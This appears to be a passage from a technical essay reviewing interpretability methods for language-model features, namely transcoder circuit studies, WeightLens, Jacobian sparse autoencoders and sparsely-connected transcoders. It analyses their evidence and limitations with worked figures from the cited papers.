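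The researchers noticed that no comma feature had appeared among the inputs, so they tested whether the comma mattered. In the original model, feature 355 reached 12.48 on "(Leisman, 1976;" and 12.13 without the comma. When they replaced all the earlier MLPs with transcoders, the two activations were 4.86 and 4.91. The comma made little difference in either case, but the feature reached only about 40% of its original activation with the transcoders. A prediction of what a feature means can therefore be correct even when the full list of inputs leaves much of its activation unexplained.

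This study was also not fully blind, because the researchers could use layer-0 activations from the hidden contexts. Layer-0 features in GPT-2 mostly respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active comes close to reading the text. For this reason, seven of the nine studies were "restricted", meaning that the researchers could use only the fixed connections to layer-0 features, without knowing which of those features were active. These seven studies are better evidence than the citation study, although the citation study is the clearest example.

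### The other eight studies

The full results were:

| Feature | Hypothesis | What the contexts showed | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | As predicted | Success |
| 1447 | The word "All" | As predicted | Success |
| 6569 | "Said" or "told" in an interview | As predicted | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" starting a clause | As predicted | Success |
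| 6414 | Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | As predicted | Success |
| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, possibly in legal text | The same, in any kind of text | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A mixture of local contexts | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects in general | Failure |

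All features except 355 and 235 were restricted. Five successes out of nine is a good result for features picked at random, since a wild guess would almost never be right. But some of the successes were easier than others. Feature 1447 responds to a single word, and its largest contribution came from the current token (3.5, compared with at most 0.23 from the surrounding text). For 6414, the correct prediction was that the feature has no clear meaning. The researchers also judged their own predictions, and their standard seems to vary a little. Their hypotheses for 2725 and 9030 were both too narrow, but they counted one as mostly a success and the other as a failure.

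The interview feature is probably the best of the successes. Its inputs on the current token pointed to "interview" and "interviewed", so the word could have been a noun or a verb. The strongest connections from two tokens earlier came from features for "In", which suggested the noun. The remaining clues were inputs for "said", "told" and "allegedly". The researchers combined these clues into one phrase, and the top contexts matched it.

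In the study of "caught", the main input was a layer-7 feature with strong connections from layer-0 features for "caught", "captured" and "catch". The researchers expected synonyms, but the top contexts contained only "caught". A positive connection shows that a word raises the feature's activation, but the effect of "captured" may be too weak to matter. All the top contexts also used "caught" as a participle. In a follow-up test, the feature reached 19.97 on "He was caught" and only 0.81 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the activations were 16.45 and 9.00. The transcoders had lost most of the distinction, so even a perfect interpretation of their features would have missed much of it.

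The failure on feature 479 had a different cause. Across three contexts, the researchers found inputs connected to "estimated", "total", "with", "annual" and "revenue", which led them to the hypothesis "with a total estimated...". They also found inputs for "airport", for "spree" and "havoc", and for groups of people, but set these aside as inconclusive. The hypothesis matched many of the strongest contexts, but many of the weaker ones looked quite different. An analyst who follows the rules can still read a pattern into the inputs, though not into the contexts. In retrospect, the researchers thought the many contributions from attention heads might have been a warning sign.

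### Better transcoders

Some of these errors came from the transcoders, and later designs may reduce them. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared SAEs with ordinary transcoders and with "skip transcoders", which add a linear function of the MLP's input to the output. They scored the features' descriptions on detection and fuzzing, the two tests from Paulo's earlier work. For Pythia-160M, with 32 features active at a time, the results were:

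| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Increase in the model's loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The ordinary transcoder's features were easier to describe than the SAE's, but replacing the MLP with it did slightly more damage to the model. The skip transcoder did better on all three measures. The advantage in readability was smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where fuzzing accuracy was 80.5% for the SAE and 84.6% for the skip transcoder. Descriptions of transcoder features also remained more accurate at weak activations, which matters for circuits because an input feature may contribute without being near its maximum.

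This comparison is about single features, and the researchers didn't trace any circuits. The added linear function would add a term to the formula for connection strength, because an input feature could also reach the output feature through the skip matrix of a layer in between. The strength would still not depend on the context. But if much of the influence runs through the skip matrices, a readable set of transcoder features could leave out part of the explanation.

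### Explanations from weights alone

Even the restricted studies used activations on hidden text. The fixed connection strengths are informative even without activations. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Some layer-10 features receive the starting year through a particular attention head, and their strongest fixed connections through that head came from layer-0 features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers already knew what the layer-10 features were for, so the result is evidence that the connection strengths are informative, but not that someone could use them to predict a feature's meaning.

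*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of reading with a method called WeightLens, which works through a model's transcoders from the first layer to the last. For each feature, it computes the de-embedding and keeps the tokens whose scores are far above the rest. It then finds the earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds the tokens from their descriptions. Finally, it runs each token through the model and discards those that don't activate the feature, leaving the rest as the description. The method doesn't require collecting passages or asking a language model to summarise them.

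Keeping only unusually strong connections is meant to deal with interference, where two features have a sizeable connection strength that means nothing in practice. Another remedy is to weight connections by how often the features are active together. The last step matters because some strong connections don't have the expected effect when the model runs. This step also excludes features that need context, presumably including ones like the feature for semicolons in citations, since a semicolon by itself isn't a citation.

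WeightLens produced a description for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Golimblevskaia and colleagues then had a language model judge the descriptions for about 250 features per layer in Gemma. The WeightLens descriptions generally did at least as well as descriptions written from top-activating contexts on two measures: whether a model could use the description to write text that activates the feature, and whether the feature responded more to that text than to random passages. Descriptions from contexts did better on purity, which measures whether the feature is active mainly on text that matches the description. A list of tokens can therefore be correct but omit much of what activates the feature.

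Most of the features without a description depend on context, and such features are common. Of the 41 transcoder features that Dunefsky and colleagues judged interpretable in Pythia-410M, only 6 seemed to respond to particular tokens regardless of context, compared with 16 of 38 for the SAE. Where WeightLens fails, descriptions based on contexts also tend to be poor, so a failure may mean that the feature is hard to explain by any method.

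For these features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues go back to reading contexts, but use the attention formula to choose which words to read. Their second method, CircuitLens, hides every word in a passage except those that activate the feature or contribute strongly through attention. For example, one layer-12 feature in Gemma is active on a variety of nouns with no obvious theme. The words that contribute through attention include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", as well as earlier mentions of what the noun refers to. The feature seems to respond to references to something the text has already introduced, which a reader who looked only at the active tokens would probably have missed.

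CircuitLens also groups a feature's contexts by which inputs contribute to them. Features in layer 7 had an average of 4.5 groups, compared with 1.05 in layer 0. The number depends on the settings of the grouping algorithm, which the researchers say need more work. If the groups are real, many features have more than one list of inputs. An analyst who traces two or three contexts, as in the blind studies, could then easily see only one of those lists.

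### Reading what a feature does to the output

Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, also explain features without activating contexts, but they mainly use a feature's effect on the output rather than its inputs. They multiply an SAE feature's decoder vector by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The result shows which tokens the feature would make more likely if it affected the output directly. They applied this to 100 SAEs from two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B.

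A feature counts as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, the model represents those tokens with similar vectors, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few tokens. A feature that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" would probably qualify. On average, 24.0% of the features in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 23.3% in Llama qualified.

The figure of about a quarter is not very informative by itself, because Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median score in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features necessarily pass each test. If the scores were independent, one feature in eight would pass all three. If the scores were roughly normal, with correlations like those they report for Gemma-2-9B (0.53 to 0.69), the share would be about 26% to 31%. They inspected hundreds of features to check that the thresholds were sensible,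 and they acknowledge that other thresholds would change the percentages.

In Gemma, the share of semantic features is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama, it climbs from near zero in the first layers to over 60% in the last. Early Llama features look meaningful only when Liu and Deng compare their encoder vectors with the token embeddings, which is the same calculation as a de-embedding. WeightLens also finds fewer describable features in the middle layers of both models. So tokens alone explain features worst in the middle layers, where a list of input features would be most useful.

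About three-quarters of the features have no clear effect on particular output tokens. Liu and Deng suggest that many of these direct attention instead. They identified candidates by multiplying decoder vectors by the matrices that determine where the next layer's attention heads attend. They removed each candidate from the model in turn and compared the effect with that of removing a similar feature their method hadn't picked out. The typical effect on attention was at least 43 times larger for features that concentrate a head's attention on a few others, and at least 9 times larger for features that attract attention.

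The transcoder formula doesn't count a feature's effect on attention, because Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weights $A_s$ as given. Suppose one feature makes a head attend to a surname, and the surname then activates an output feature. The list of inputs will include the surname but not the feature that directed the head to it. The list may look complete, but it won't explain why the output feature stays inactive in another passage with the same surname.

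## Reading linked pairs of features in Jacobian sparse autoencoders

A transcoder replaces the model's MLP, and Olah (2025) warns that such a replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) keep the original MLP and train one SAE on its input and another on its output. They measure the connection between an input feature and an output feature by the derivative of the output feature's activation with respect to the input feature's activation. Their training also pushes most of these derivatives close to zero, which should leave each output feature connected to only a few input features. An appendix shows contexts for five strongly connected pairs, so a reader can check whether the two features' meanings fit together.

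### Training for short lists

Both SAEs are TopK SAEs. On each token, a TopK SAE keeps the *k* features with the highest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty on the activations. Farnik and colleagues mostly use *k* = 32. Their loss is

$$\text{loss} = E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|}{k^2}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the mean squared errors of the two SAEs' reconstructions of the MLP's input and output, and $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature *i* with respect to input feature *j*. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix, which gives the method its name. The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The third, weighted by the constant λ, penalises the total size of the derivatives. If λ is zero, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs independently.

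The third term resembles the L1 penalty in the regressions by Riggs and his co-authors, but they used theirs to shorten the input lists after the features were fixed. Here the penalty applies during training and changes the features themselves, so the dictionaries tend to have features with few connections. Raising λ makes the reconstructions worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. For Pythia-410M, the researchers chose λ = 0.5, which makes the Jacobian much sparser than with ordinary SAEs and damages the model's predictions only slightly more.

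The full Jacobian is too large to compute, since with 32,000 features in each dictionary it has about a billion entries for every token. But only *k* input features and *k* output features are active on any one token, where *k* is 32. An inactive output feature stays at zero when an input changes slightly, so its derivatives are zero. An inactive input feature could have a nonzero derivative, but switching it on would make 33 features active, and the input SAE never produces more than 32. Farnik and colleagues exclude this case by applying the TopK step again before decoding, which leaves the activations unchanged but makes the derivative zero for every inactive input. Only a *k* × *k* block of 1,024 entries remains, about a millionth of the full matrix.

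For a standard MLP with one hidden layer, each entry in this block has a simple formula:

$$J_{ij} = \mathbf{e}_i^T\, W_2\, \text{diag}\big(\phi'(\mathbf{z})\big)\, W_1\, \mathbf{d}_j$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The input feature adds its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ to the MLP's input, and $W_1$ converts this into a change in the input to each neuron. Each neuron then scales its change by $\phi'(\mathbf{z})$, the slope of its activation function at its current input. $W_2$ converts the neurons' changes into a change in the MLP's output, and the encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ measures how much of that change reaches the output feature. Only the slopes depend on the context, whereas a transcoder's connection strength is the same in every context.

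Training a pair of these SAEs on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes. Training one ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so the penalty added only about six minutes to the time needed to train two.

Restricting the Jacobian to active features hides a connection wherever the input feature suppresses the output feature completely. In the earlier formula for "said" without a quotation, for example, the input feature for verbs after a quotation lowers the output feature. Wherever it lowers the output to zero, the derivative is also zero, so the connection doesn't appear in the data.

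A short list of features is useful only if the features are still interpretable. Farnik and colleagues scored descriptions of the features with fuzzing, the marked-token test from Paulo and colleagues. Jacobian SAEs scored very similarly to ordinary SAEs in every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410M and every layer of Pythia-70M. Farnik's announcement of the paper, *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, adds that Jacobian SAEs may score slightly higher, though perhaps not significantly, and that fuzzing can be a problematic test. For example, ordinary SAEs score about as well on randomly initialised networks as on trained ones. The scores are therefore decent evidence that the penalty doesn't harm individual features, but weaker evidence that the features are meaningful.

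The penalty might also shrink all the derivatives without concentrating them in fewer connections. To check this, the researchers compared measures that depend on all the derivatives with measures that depend mainly on the largest few. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the derivatives became slightly smaller overall, but most of the change was a real increase in sparsity. The researchers also found sparser Jacobians in trained models than in copies with randomly reset weights. A commenter on the announcement objected that a trained MLP with smaller outputs would give the same result, because the comparison counts derivatives above fixed thresholds. Farnik agreed that the comparison needed more data.

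### How well a slope describes a connection

A derivative gives the effect of a very small change. An input feature could have a derivative of zero and still matter if the output responds only to a large change in the input. Farnik and colleagues therefore lowered an input feature's activation by 1, kept the other inputs fixed, and compared the change in the output feature with the size of the derivative. This was a substantial change, since the median input activation was 2.5. The two numbers nearly matched for 97.7% of 10 million pairs in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and for 97.5% of 10,000 pairs in layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

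Farnik and colleagues also traced the whole curve for 10,000 pairs, varying the input from zero to at least 5. Of these curves, 88% were straight lines, and another 10% resembled a JumpReLU, a function that is zero up to a threshold and then jumps to a straight line. The remaining 2% were neither, though most of these curved only gently. The researchers don't say which model they used for this count, but the accompanying plots come from layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

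These tests of linearity are stronger than the one by Riggs and his co-authors, which compared two ways of predicting activations that had already occurred. Here the researchers changed an input and recomputed the output through the model's own MLP. However, the 97.7% figure covers all pairs of active features, and the penalty has made most of their derivatives tiny. A pair with a tiny derivative passes whenever the output barely moves, so the figure is weak evidence about the strong connections, which are the ones a reader would list.

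The failures also matter more than their number suggests. In Pythia-70M, 2.1% of the pairs had a derivative near zero but a large change in the output. Typically, the output feature was close to a jump, and lowering the input feature dropped the output to zero, probably because the output feature fell out of the top 32. Each input feature is paired with 32 active output features, so at a failure rate of 2.3%, the derivatives fail to predict the change in about 0.7 outputs per input on average.

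Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this problem in ordinary TopK SAEs on the residual stream. He set one active feature to zero and looked at the SAE one layer later. In 74% to 89% of cases, a different set of features became active there. When this happened, the features that entered or left the set accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change. For one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, the derivatives predicted the change with a median relative error of 0.739, where predicting no change at all would score 1. When Li used the same derivatives to update every feature's score and then selected the top features again, the error fell to 0.121. So the slopes were mostly right, and the error came from assuming that the same features would stay active. (On a test of subject-verb agreement, though, the corrected activations predicted the model's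 output less well.)

Li's results don't transfer directly to Jacobian SAEs. The connections he studied pass through a whole transformer block, he removed features entirely instead of lowering them by 1, and his SAEs had no penalty on their derivatives. But Jacobian SAEs probably have some version of the same problem, because they also use TopK selection. Their Jacobian has only zeros for output features that are not yet active, so it can't be used to predict when one of them will enter the top 32.

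An output can also be linear in each input separately without being a weighted sum of them. In the earlier invented example, the output is 0.4 times the activation of "not" times the activation of "bad". If "bad" has an activation of 2, the derivative for "not" is 0.8, and lowering "not" by 1 lowers the output by exactly 0.8, so the pair passes the test. If "bad" has an activation of 4 in another context, the pair also passes, but the derivative is 1.6. A linear relationship in each context is therefore compatible with an AND, and a reader needs to know how much the slope varies between contexts.

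The appendix has some data on how much the derivatives vary across tokens. For the median pair in layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the average size of the derivative is 0.00068, and the median standard deviation across tokens is 0.00026, nearly 40% of that. In layer 3 of Pythia-70M the proportion is about 25%. The derivatives therefore seem to vary moderately, whereas a transcoder's connection strengths are fixed. These are rough estimates, because half of the pairs in Pythia-410M were active together on six tokens or fewer.

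### Five displayed pairs

To find pairs to read, Farnik and colleagues ran the models on the first 10,000 records of the English part of C4, a large collection of web text. For each model, they ranked the pairs by the average size of their nonzero derivatives and kept the top 32. They cut the text into contexts of 16 tokens, kept those in which the pair had a nonzero derivative on at least one token, and sorted these contexts by the pair's largest derivative in each. They chose five pairs to show the range of patterns they saw. All five come from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and the paper gives a table of 12 contexts for each.

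In the first pair, both features are active on the fragments before "'t" in negative contractions, such as "didn", "couldn" and "isn". All 12 contexts contain such a fragment. The pair for "non-" is just as consistent, with examples like "non-profit", "Non-Seismic" and "NON-GMO". However, two of its contexts describe the same treatment for facial wrinkles and two others concern non-surgical chin procedures, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than 12 independent passages would be.

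The two features in the "there" pair differ slightly. The output feature is active on "there" and on modal verbs that follow it, as in "there may be" and "there would be". The input feature is strongly active on those modal verbs but only weakly on "there" itself. In 11 of the 12 contexts, "there" follows "that", "whether" or "if", a pattern the researchers' description leaves out. The exception is "but in present, there". Either feature might respond specifically to "there" at the start of a subordinate clause, or the features might respond to "there" everywhere, with a larger derivative in subordinate clauses. We can't tell which from these contexts, because the researchers sorted them by derivative.

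The researchers describe the fourth pair as weakly active on tokens within German proper nouns. Some contexts fit this description: Greifswald is a German city, Hannes Schwandt has a German name, and the Steppenwolf Theatre Company takes its name from a German word. But two contexts mention Bergen County, which is in New Jersey, three advertise Cadbury eggs at a retailer called Engen, and one is an Indonesian advertisement containing the word "bergaransi". Another mentions a horse owner called Jon Lindo, whose name isn't obviously German. A label based on spelling, such as "fragments that look German, such as 'berg' and 'en'", would cover more of the contexts than one based on a kind of name.

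The food-service pair fits its contexts least well. Many of them do concern food service, including mentions of chefs, breweries, a chocolate shop and a "Certified Food Protection Manager". But one is about a theatre's repertory production of Peter Pan, and another is about ordering something in fluorescent green or orange. A third is about "catering" to Japanese tourists, apparently in the sense of suiting their tastes, and a fourth mentions eating out only as an example in an argument about deflation. Several of the poor fits contain a word associated with food service, such as "ordering" or "catering", so the features may partly respond to particular words rather than to the subject.

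The poor fits are weak grounds for rejecting either of these last two pairs, because the 12 contexts are those with the largest derivatives, which may not be the ones where the features are most active. In the German pair, the output feature never exceeds 1.5 in the table, and the researchers call the activations weak. Descriptions tend to be least reliable at weak activations, as the Arabic-script feature showed. Either feature might have a much clearer meaning in the contexts that activate it most, and that meaning might not be German names.

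### What each input contributes

For each context, the tables list the largest derivative, the largest input activation and the largest output activation. If the connection is linear, the product of the first two is an upper bound on the input's contribution on any token in that context. The actual contribution may be much smaller, because the two maxima may fall on different tokens.

In the first context for "there", the derivative is at most 0.335 and the input activation at most 0.574, so the input contributes at most about 0.19. The output feature peaks at 4.708, so about 96% of that peak comes from elsewhere. In the first context for negative contractions, the derivative reaches 0.399 and the input activation 19.37, so the input could contribute at most about 7.7. The output feature peaks at 6.18, so this input could supply all of it.

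The table below shows the same calculation for all 60 contexts. The last column is the ceiling divided by the output's peak in the same context.

| Pair | Largest derivative | Input peak | Output peak | Ceiling as a share of output: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative contractions | 0.389–0.399 | 16.8–22.1 | 5.7–7.4 | 116% (113–125%) |
| "There" | 0.332–0.335 | 0.5–7.6 | 4.5–5.0 | 5% (3–55%) |
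| German proper nouns | 0.273–0.279 | 1.1–3.5 | 0.6–1.4 | 55% (33–114%) |
| "Non-" | 0.249–0.253 | 14.7–18.4 | 3.6–4.4 | 105% (101–109%) |
| Food service | 0.227–0.233 | 1.0–5.8 | 0.9–3.4 | 22% (8–57%) |

The "non-" pair comes closest to a complete explanation. In all 12 contexts, the ceiling is within 9% of the output's peak, and both features are active on the same short piece of text, so their maxima probably coincide. For contractions, the ceiling is consistently too high, which suggests that biases or other inputs lower the output by about 1.

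For "there", the ceiling is below 7% in nine of the 12 contexts. It is highest, at about 55%, in the two contexts with "may" and "would". The maxima are also most likely to fall on different tokens in those two, since the input is strongest on the modal verb and the output may peak on "there". The connection is one of the 32 strongest in the layer by derivative, yet the input contributes little to the output in most of the displayed contexts. A large derivative means that the output feature *would* rise quickly if the input became more active, not that the input is making the output active now.

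Ranking inputs by derivative would put the "there" connection above the "non-" connection, although the "non-" input accounts for far more of its output. Comparing derivatives across output features is also a problem because, as a commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* pointed out, stretching the model's activations along one output feature's direction makes all of that feature's derivatives larger without meaningfully changing the computation. Ranking inputs by their share of the output's activation would avoid both problems.

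The tables also list only the absolute value of each derivative, so a reader can't tell directly whether an input raises or lowers its output. Whether two meanings fit depends on the sign, since an input that lowers the output should describe something the output excludes. For "non-", the close match between ceiling and output makes a positive connection very likely. For "there", an input that slightly suppresses the output would produce the same table. Negative connections are common in this layer. From the averages that Farnik and colleagues report, with every pair counted equally, negative values make up about 64% of the sum of the derivatives' absolute values.

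### Pairs and complete lists

In four of the five pairs, the input and output features have the same description. That isn't surprising, given that Lerner and colleagues found many features that pass through from one layer to the next. An MLP might well strengthen information already in the residual stream. But saying that the feature for "non-" is active because an earlier feature for "non-" is active explains little. It identifies where the output feature comes from, but not how the model combines simpler information into something new.

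The way the researchers collected the contexts also makes the descriptions likely to match. A derivative is nonzero only when both features are active on the same token, so every displayed context activates both. The reader describes the two features from the same 12 passages, so the descriptions will naturally overlap. Two unconnected features that both respond to "non-" would look equally coherent in such a table. The evidence that the features are connected comes from the derivative, and the match in meaning adds little to it. A stricter check would describe each feature from its own top-activating contexts and then compare the descriptions.

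Such a check might give quite different results, because the three quantities in Farnik and colleagues' tables (input activation, output activation and derivative) are only weakly correlated across tokens. Farnik and colleagues had expected them to correlate, but most of the correlations were only about 0.1 in a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M. Although the sample was small and covered pairs in general, not just the strongest, contexts chosen for a large derivative will often differ from those where either feature is most active. The weak correlation between input and output activations also suggests that a typical output feature depends on much more than any one of its inputs.

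The five tables can't show what else an output feature depends on, because each covers one input and one output, and an output feature can have up to 32 active inputs on a single token. For "there", we would need to know which other inputs supply the missing 95% or so, and whether their meanings fit. The method produces the numbers needed to look for them. One could take a token where the output feature is active, multiply each active input's derivative by its activation, and see how many inputs it takes to approach the output's true value. Repeating this over many tokens would give a coverage figure. The appendix gives neither a list of inputs nor a coverage figure for any output feature, so the pairs are evidence about single connections rather than complete explanations.

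Farnik and colleagues found the pairs "generally interpretable", but they call the problem of interpreting them properly "very subtle and complex" and leave it to later work. A commenter on the announcement said the method would be more convincing with a compelling qualitative example or a clear improvement on an interpretability measure, and Farnik agreed. She also said the penalty might make the SAEs miss important causal connections, and asked how anyone could tell whether the resulting sparse graph is the true one.

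Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, tested part of this by cutting connections in a four-layer model with only 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. If a few connections account for most of the computation, removing the rest should change the model's predictions very little. For each MLP, they ranked the connections between input and output features by strength, kept only the strongest, and measured how much the predictions changed. They repeated this with different numbers of connections and combined the results into one score.

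Jacobian SAEs had a total score over the four layers that was 8.5% better than that of ordinary TopK SAEs. They were 24.5% and 9.6% better in the two middle layers but 14.1% worse in the last. In the first layer they were several times worse, although the scores were very small and Fillingham and colleagues suspect they tuned λ poorly. The overall improvement is modest for a method designed to produce sparse connections, though larger models might give different results. Each score also covers a whole layer, so it could improve even if the short lists of inputs for many output features left out the most important ones.

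## Features trained to depend on only a few inputs

Jacobian SAEs push most connections close to zero, but the inputs that matter to an output feature can still change from one token to the next. Jacob Drori's post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes a stricter method. Each feature can depend only on a fixed set of earlier features, chosen during training, and every other connection is exactly zero. In principle this set is the complete list of the feature's inputs, but in practice the lists are long and leave out two kinds of influence.

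### The long tail of weak connections

The many weak connections in an ordinary dictionary can outweigh a strong one. Suppose that 61 input features are active on a token, each with an activation of 2. One has a connection strength of 0.5, so it contributes 1. The other 60 have strengths of 0.05 or −0.05, so each contributes 0.1 or −0.1. If all 60 contributions are positive, they add up to 6, and the strong input supplies only a seventh of the total. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, but their sum is still typically about 0.8, positive or negative.

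The strong input may fit the output feature perfectly, but its contexts don't show how little it contributes. Reading the weak inputs doesn't help much either, because each contributes almost nothing alone and a different 60 may be active on the next token.

### Virtual weights and masks

Drori trained two dictionaries, each with 4,096 features, for each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. One is an SAE that reconstructs the output of the attention heads. The other is a cross-layer transcoder, which reads the layer's input and helps reconstruct the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. The first of the method's two main settings is L0, the number of features active on each token, which was 16 per dictionary.

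The connection strengths, which Drori calls virtual weights, are the same dot products that Dunefsky and colleagues used:

$$V_{ij} = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

Here *i* is the later feature and *j* the earlier one. A cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate decoder vector for each MLP it helps to reconstruct, so $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the sum of its decoder vectors for the MLPs that come before the later feature. When the later feature belongs to an attention SAE, each attention head has its own virtual weight, which includes the matrix that determines what the head copies.

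A mask then removes most of these connections. Leaving out biases and attention, a feature's activation is

$$a_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j M_{ij}\, V_{ij}\, a_j\Big)$$

where σ is the dictionary's activation function and each mask entry $M_{ij}$ is either 0 or 1. Behind each entry is an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and the entry is 1 when this number exceeds 0.5. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 gives training no useful gradient, so the method uses the gradient of the underlying number instead. A penalty on the mask pushes its entries towards zero. The strength of this penalty controls the second setting, C, the average number of connections per feature. (Drori measures it as a median, counting only features that activate at least once in about a million tokens.)

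The mask can remove interference, such as a large virtual weight between two features that are never active together. It can also keep negative weights, so a list may include inputs that suppress the output.

The dictionaries run in two modes. In the ordinary mode, each dictionary reads the model's real activations. In the sparse mode, each feature's activation comes from its listed inputs, whose activations come from their own listed inputs, and so on. Training penalises reconstruction errors in both modes and differences between the two. Without the ordinary mode, the dictionaries might learn to reproduce the activations by mechanisms very different from the model's own.

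### Error and the number of connections

If the weak connections matter, removing them should make the reconstruction worse. Drori trained dictionaries with six mask penalties, from 0 to 0.01, on 200 million tokens each, and measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the dictionaries fail to reproduce. As expected, this fraction falls as C rises, but it remains high throughout, partly because ordinary SAEs and transcoders with the same settings also reconstruct these activations poorly.

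Drori subtracted the error of the ordinary dictionaries to separate the two problems. The remaining excess error also falls as C rises, but it levels off above zero, even when the mask removes nothing. In the sparse mode, each layer works from the imperfect output of the layers before it, so errors accumulate. Only the excess above this plateau comes from having fewer connections.

Many features also stopped activating during training. A dictionary with fewer than 12.5% of its features still active has fewer working features than the 512 entries in the model's activation vectors. The transcoder in layer 3 may be near that point, since 22 of its first 25 features were dead. Ordinary dictionaries lose about as many features as the ordinary mode does, which suggests that sparse connections aren't the main cause, but the sparse mode loses more.

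### Twelve features that nobody chose

The case studies come from a run with C at about 100. To avoid cherry-picking, Drori took the first three live features from each of four dictionaries, the attention SAEs and transcoders of layers 2 and 3. He looked at the top-activating contexts of each feature and of a few inputs with the largest virtual weights. He comments on the inputs of five of the twelve features.

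The best match is a feature for biographies of notable people, especially the parts about their education. Its strongest inputs look much like the feature itself, which explains little, so the match appeared only when Drori followed the connections back a second step. Some of the features there are for words such as "university" and "faculty", and others are for the openings of encyclopedia-style descriptions, such as an article that begins by saying Arsenal is a football club. An encyclopedia entry that mentions a university is quite likely to be a biography with a section on education.

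A feature for news about companies or countries also has sensible input features, each supplying part of its meaning. They respond to words like "business" and "corporation", names of countries, and names of news outlets.

The third feature is active on capitalised words after "of", and its strongest inputs respond to forms of "of". Drori counts one of them as a poor fit because it responds specifically to "of the". That may be too strict, since a capitalised word can follow "of the", as in "President of the United States", and if the connection is negative, the input could be excluding such cases. Checking the sign of the weight and a few contexts where both features are active would help to determine whether the input fits.

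This feature has 169 inputs, out of 16,384 features in the dictionaries of layers 0 and 1. Most of the 169 seem to respond to "of" in different contexts. Drori attributes this to feature splitting, where a dictionary has many narrow features instead of the broad one that the later computation uses. The list is coherent, so a reader who examined five of these inputs would understand the idea, but they would miss most of the contexts. One remedy is to treat such inputs as a single group, as Anthropic does in its circuit graphs. A dictionary with both the broad and the narrow features would be easier to read, but it would tend to count the same information twice when reconstructing the activations.

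The other two features have inputs that fit less well. One is active on mentions of two or three of something, such as "three apples", while a strong input responds to "multi-", "double-" and "twin-". Drori calls these contexts related but distinct. Both involve number, which a lenient reader might accept as a connection, but "twin-engine" isn't a count of engines in the way that "three apples" is a count of apples. The other feature is active on tokens that follow a separate "y", and sometimes "w", "x", "z" or "k". One of its strongest inputs responds to tokens after words like "digital", "visual" and "real". These words all end in "-al", but that has no obvious connection to a separate letter such as "y".

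Three of the remaining seven output features are hard to interpret on their own. Drori found no pattern in the contexts of one transcoder feature in layer 3, so there is no interpretation to compare its inputs with. Another feature is active on line breaks in what may be lists of Wikipedia categories, but also on "etc". He tentatively describes the third as "repetitions/lists of things?". The other four have clearer descriptions: tokens after the letter "m", line breaks inside parentheses in code, function definitions, and the second of two classes of objects.

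On this evidence, the connections often make sense, but not reliably. Drori doubts that they give much more insight than the largest virtual weights in standard SAEs would, and says he should have compared the two. He expects obvious gains only for features with fewer than about 20 connections. With 100 or more, a reader goes back to inspecting the strongest few, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

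### Influences missing from the lists

Even all 169 inputs do not fully determine the output. The sparse mode takes its attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream from the original model, so its lists have the same gap as those of Dunefsky and colleagues. For example, the feature that follows "of" needs a capitalised word, but the capital letter may affect where the head attends, and the list would not show that effect. Predicting the output on a new passage also requires running the original model first.

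The second omission is a direct contribution that every feature receives from the residual stream at the start of the model. Drori left this connection dense, meaning the mask doesn't apply to it and C doesn't count it. In Pythia, the residual stream at that point contains only the token's initial vector, so the dense contribution to a transcoder feature is a lookup table with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The feature for line breaks inside parentheses could get "line break" from this table, and its listed inputs would then need to supply only "inside parentheses in code".

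A list of input features can therefore look incomplete when it isn't, because the missing contribution comes from the table, or look convincing even when most of the activation comes from the table. The post doesn't report how much of any feature's activation comes from each source. The gap seems fixable, since a de-embedding would make the table readable. Drori says he would ideally have used an SAE there, which would turn the dense contribution into ordinary inputs.

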